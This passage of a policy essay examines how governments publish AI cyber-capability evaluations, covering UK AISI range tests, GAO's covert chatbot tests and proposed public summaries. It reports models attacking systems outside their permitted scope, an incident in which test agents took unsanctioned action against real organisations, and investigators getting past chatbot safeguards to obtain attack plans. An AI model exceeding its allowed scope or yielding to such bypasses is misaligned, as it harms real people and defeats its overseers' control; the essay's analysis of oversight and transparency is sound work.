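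### The result in graded form

Governments can publish much more than a verdict of "safe" or "dangerous", which leaves out most of what testers learned. UK AISI did so in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. The testers ran Anthropic's model on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that they estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16.

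Because UK AISI gave the number of attempts, readers can see how uncertain the result is. By a standard statistical estimate, 3 successes in 10 could reflect a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The testers also reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, of industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so they warned readers not to conclude that it was bad at industrial attacks.

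UK AISI kept publishing as new models appeared. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) covers its September results, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts from December.

| Model and date | Published result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts | First model to do so |
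| GPT-5.5, a few weeks later | Completed one of the simulated attacks from start to finish | Second model to do so |
| GPT-6 Astra, 28 September | Attacked simulated software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs | 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, none for GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 1 December | Broke into a hardened simulated network in all 11 completed runs | 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, none for GPT-5.6 Sol |

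The Mythos Preview post contains no prompts, attack code or list of the flaws the model used, but most readers lose little without them. It matters more that UK AISI did not say whether Anthropic's safeguards were on, whether the model crossed any government threshold, or what ministers did about the result.

The meaning of a test score can depend heavily on whether the model's safeguards were on. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that testers should report results both with and without safeguards. A model that is dangerous without safeguards but reliably refuses harmful requests with them may be fit for a monitored online service, but it would not be fit for release as a download, because users could remove the safeguards. UK AISI disabled the cyber safeguards for its December test, and the abstract of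 its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect public deployment. The test shows what the models can do, but not how often the public versions would refuse.

Criminals can also use a table of scores to choose which model to try first, but the totals themselves are seldom dangerous. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a private testing firm that worked with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 cyber challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the challenges use real systems, a list of the solved ones might point to exploitable flaws, but the total does not.

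Officials can also mislead with accurate grades by choosing a flattering figure or switching tests when a result is awkward. Readers can check for this by looking for the number of runs and an older model's score on the same test. Help Net Security gives the September results only as percentages, which are consistent with 14 and 3 successes in 48 runs but also with much larger samples. The switch to a harder network in December looks sound, because UK AISI had said in April that it would build one and it also tested an older model on it.

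Journalists' headlines can also leave out how much results varied. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* used the time of the fastest of 12 runs in its headline, though the article explained that the median run took about 15 hours.

### Uncertainty and dissent

A caveat is useful when readers can see from it whether the result is likely to be overstated or understated. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many caveats that UK AISI published about the December test, most of which mean the models may have looked stronger than they would against a real company. No security team was watching the network, the testers had turned off one Windows protection, and the software lacked recent updates. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first.

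Other caveats suggest that the test may have understated the models' capabilities. Better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved their performance. UK AISI added that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared in this blog". Engadget took this to mean that the test measured only a minimum. It could also mean that UK AISI knew more than it published, and UK AISI could have worded the sentence to make clear which it meant.

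The NCSC was less precise in a companion post, where its deputy chief technology officer wrote that it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. The NCSC's own probability scale defines "likely" as 55–75% but doesn't include "perhaps likely".

Publishing doubts gives companies and ministers an excuse to dismiss a finding, but the more common failure is a standard list of caveats that would fit any test. Readers can check whether a caveat is about something that happened in the particular test, such as the setup error. It is also a good sign when testers publish something that embarrasses them. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that its security team had noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, and that AI agents in a cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.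 In October, AISI published a post on why the model involved, Mythos 5, had behaved that way.

#### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) offers a better example of published dissent. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, had asked it how people could misuse commercial AI. In spring 2026 its investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. They randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a bombing and two to an attack on the electrical grid. Each platform's safeguards responded at some point, for example by refusing a request, but the investigators got usable information from all four within 12 hours of testing. They then checked the information through research, site visits and interviews with experts.

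GAO dated *Artificial Intelligence* 16 October and released it on 18 November. The legislator who requests a GAO report can delay its release by up to 30 days, which may explain most of the gap. In the published findings, the products appear as Platforms A to D. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, GAO withheld the prompts, the methods for bypassing the safeguards and which results belonged to which product, because disclosure could help others repeat the tests.

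That is a strong reason to hide the prompts and methods, but a weaker reason to hide which product did what. GAO had another reason to withhold the product names. One test per product, split between two scenarios, cannot show which product is safest, but readers would have used the names to rank the products anyway.

GAO printed the companies' objections and answered them. According to MeriTalk, it agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured a single point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between platforms. Anthropic also objected that GAO had not compared the chatbots with ordinary internet searches. GAO replied that such a comparison would be useful but that measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope.

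Yet GAO wrote in its website summary that the platforms had produced viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months", although it had not measured speed. It also wrote that its prompts had "produced verified, feasible attacks", but the investigators had assembled the plans themselves, drawing partly on outside sources and their own experience. They did not test every instruction, and they found errors such as inaccurate maps. GAO expressed more confidence in the summary than in the report behind it, as happened with the Iraq estimate. This time the public could compare the two immediately, because GAO had published both.

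GAO could have given more detailed results without revealing a prompt. Its table uses ticks to show that every platform provided information for an attack, but not how often. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that one company told GAO that of more than 300 prompts, about a third got harmless answers, a third got refusals, and the rest were redirected to something safer. Similar counts for each platform would have shown how hard the investigators had to try to get that information.

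The secrecy may also have slowed repairs. Anthropic said it could not verify the findings, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, an Associated Press story. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes the company's request for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI evidently had more detail, because it reran the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model and reported more refusals, though GAO did not check that claim. Officials who hide a method from the public should still give it to the company that can fix the weakness, and a reporter can ask the company whether it has received the method.

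### Counting reviews and their outcomes

Readers of a single published result cannot tell how many others exist. American intelligence agencies deal with a similar problem by publishing totals. Since 2014 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence has released yearly counts of how often agencies use certain surveillance powers, without naming targets. A 2015 law requires many of these figures.

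De Mooy proposes publishing annual figures on the AI models that officials reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. Officials would choose from five outcomes: let the developer proceed, let it proceed with conditions, limit the release to a small group, have the developer wait for more evidence, or restrict the model under a named law. For example, officials might report that they reviewed 14 models in 2027, let nine proceed, set conditions for three, delayed one and restricted one. Readers would learn how common testing is, which they need to know before they conclude anything from silence about a particular model.

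Totals are easy to produce, but a small total can reveal which company was involved. If officials restricted one model and only one developer had postponed a launch, people would guess whose model it was. Surveillance law lets companies report the number of orders they receive in broad ranges to avoid this problem, but readers would learn almost nothing about AI from a range such as "between 0 and 99 reviews". Publishing exact figures some months late would be a better compromise.

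A total can also mislead. The surveillance report for 2021 estimated that the FBI had made up to 3.4 million searches for information about Americans in one set of foreign intelligence. About 1.9 million of the search terms came from a single effort to protect possible victims of foreign hackers. The next year officials changed how they counted, and the figure for 2021 fell to about 3 million. Readers therefore need to know how a total was counted and whether a single case dominates it.

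They should also check the count against cases they know about. The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before the review framework existed, so officials could truthfully leave that request out of a count of formal reviews. A report for 2026 that showed no limits on any release would be accurate but badly misleading.

UK AISI publishes broader summaries. Its first trends report, published in December 2025, drew on research on more than 30 AI systems. The report shows the general direction well, but a hospital cannot learn from it whether the model it uses passed.

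### A date for reconsidering what officials withheld

Ten years, the default period for keeping information classified, is a very long time in AI. In May 2026 UK AISI published an estimate, made internally in February, that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. By May two new models had exceeded the trend, as UK AISI pointed out, so a delay of only three months had made the estimate look dated.

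Officials should set a separate publication date for each detail in a report, because some details become safe to publish sooner than others. A software flaw becomes safer to describe as people install the fix, but an attack method can become more dangerous for a while. UK AISI found in 2026 that recent open models, which anyone can download and alter, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A method that needs the best closed model today may therefore work on an open one within a year. Officials should also decide in advance which events would bring a date forward or push it back.

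Reviewing a withheld item on a set date takes staff time, because someone has to reread the file. If the review fails, it will probably be because officials let the date pass or renew the secrecy without rereading the file. Readers can catch this if the original summary names the official responsible and promises a public answer, even if the answer is that the item will stay secret.

Officials also need a deadline for first releasing a finding, because it is of little use once the decision it bears on has been made. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out in time. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer, released the model on 16 July and planned to let people download it by 27 July. The two governments published their assessment between those dates, while companies could still prepare.

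### Proposals to make publication routine

Everything described so far depends on officials wanting to publish. Several proposals would oblige them, or the companies they test, to do so.

Bowen and colleagues propose that companies give approved government bodies their full results from tests run with and without safeguards, and give the public a shorter report that at least lists which danger thresholds a model crossed. They use Meta's Llama 3.1 to show why the public report needs minimum standards. Meta published one sentence about its tests of whether the model could help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, saying it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in attackers' abilities. Readers could not tell how Meta had tested the model or whether its safeguards were on.

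The EU has a version of this arrangement in its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code send the AI Office a full report on each of their most capable models. The final text, from July 2025, requires them to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and it lets them remove sensitive details. This gives companies wide room to withhold information, and they write the summaries themselves. The AI Office can compare a summary with the full report, but its duty of confidentiality limits what it can say about any difference. California's SB 53 instead requires a yearly public report, starting in 2027, that aggregates the safety incidents companies report to the state without naming the companies.

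A law could also require officials to write an unclassified summary of every review. De Mooy wants late reports to trigger a penalty, such as automatic notice to an inspector general or Congress, and wants the whole programme to expire if officials keep failing to report. This would get summaries published but would not guarantee that they were honest, since officials also published a version of the Iraq estimate, and it was misleading.

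Outside reviewers with security clearances could check the published summary against the classified file. Britain tried this in 2016, when Parliament was debating whether to let intelligence agencies collect data in bulk. David Anderson, a barrister and then the independent reviewer of terrorism laws, led a small cleared team that read secret case files and questioned the agencies. His published report found a proven operational case for three of the powers and a "distinct (though not yet proven)" case for the fourth. Critics could still object that the government had chosen him and that they couldn't read the files. Readers can judge such a review by who appoints the reviewers, whether they saw the raw test logs, and whether they can publish a disagreement without the agency's consent.

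For the most sensitive systems, *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) suggests using invented scenarios that let outsiders test a model without seeing classified data. Outsiders could then check the method even if they never saw the official result.

Two American bills address parts of this problem. According to De Mooy in August 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for the most advanced systems, which could produce evidence that the public can read. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, reports would go only to Congress, whose members would have to decide whether to tell anyone else. Either bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027. After that date, readers will need to check whether its sponsors have reintroduced it and whether the duties to publish survived.

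A mandatory summary checked by a reviewer with a security clearance looks the most promising, because the mandate ensures that officials publish something and the reviewer makes it harder for them to mislead the public.

### A model public summary

The summary below covers the invented water-utility test of March 2027 and adds some invented details. A real summary would name the model and the company.

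> *CAISSI cyber test of Model M: public summary, 20 April 2027*
>
> We review models that may be able to take control of essential equipment without human help. Model M crossed our threshold for this ability. We gave it common hacking tools and access to a simulated water utility. With its safeguards off, it took control of the pumps in 9 of 20 runs. With them on, it did so in 1 of 20. Nobody helped it, and we stopped each run after 12 hours. The company's previous model succeeded in 2 of 20 runs with its safeguards off. With so few runs, Model M's true success rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds without safeguards, and as high as a quarter with them. The simulated utility had no staff watching for intruders, which made the task easier, but the time limit made it harder. We have moderate confidence that the model could attack a small, poorly defended utility, and low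 confidence that it could attack a well-defended one. One of our six reviewers thought that 20 runs were too few to justify delaying the model. The model used a real flaw in a pump controller, so we asked the company to delay release by three weeks while utilities installed a fix. It agreed, and the model goes on sale today. This was our fourth review of 2027. Of the other three models, two proceeded without conditions and one with conditions. We have withheld five things. Our director will reconsider each one as the attached table sets out and will publish the decision, even if we continue to withhold it.

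The table that goes with it would explain each omission:

| Withheld | Reason | What readers lose | When the director will reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw and the controller's maker | Some utilities may not have installed the fix | Outside researchers cannot confirm that the flaw was serious | 20 July 2027 |
| The prompts and the testers' software | They would help anyone with a similar model | Nobody outside can repeat the test exactly | 20 April 2028, or sooner if someone else publishes the method |
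| The design of the simulated network | Developers could train future models on it | Readers cannot judge how realistic it was | When testers retire the network |
| The exact pass mark | A developer could train a model to score just below it | Readers cannot check that every company faced the same mark, though a cleared auditor can | When a new mark replaces it |
| The names of the other three models | Their developers have not agreed to publication | Readers cannot compare the four decisions | When each developer releases its model |

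The first omission is hardest on the public, because residents cannot find out whether their utility uses the controller. Until July, they can ask the utility whether it has installed all the urgent fixes it has received. The utility can answer that without naming any equipment.
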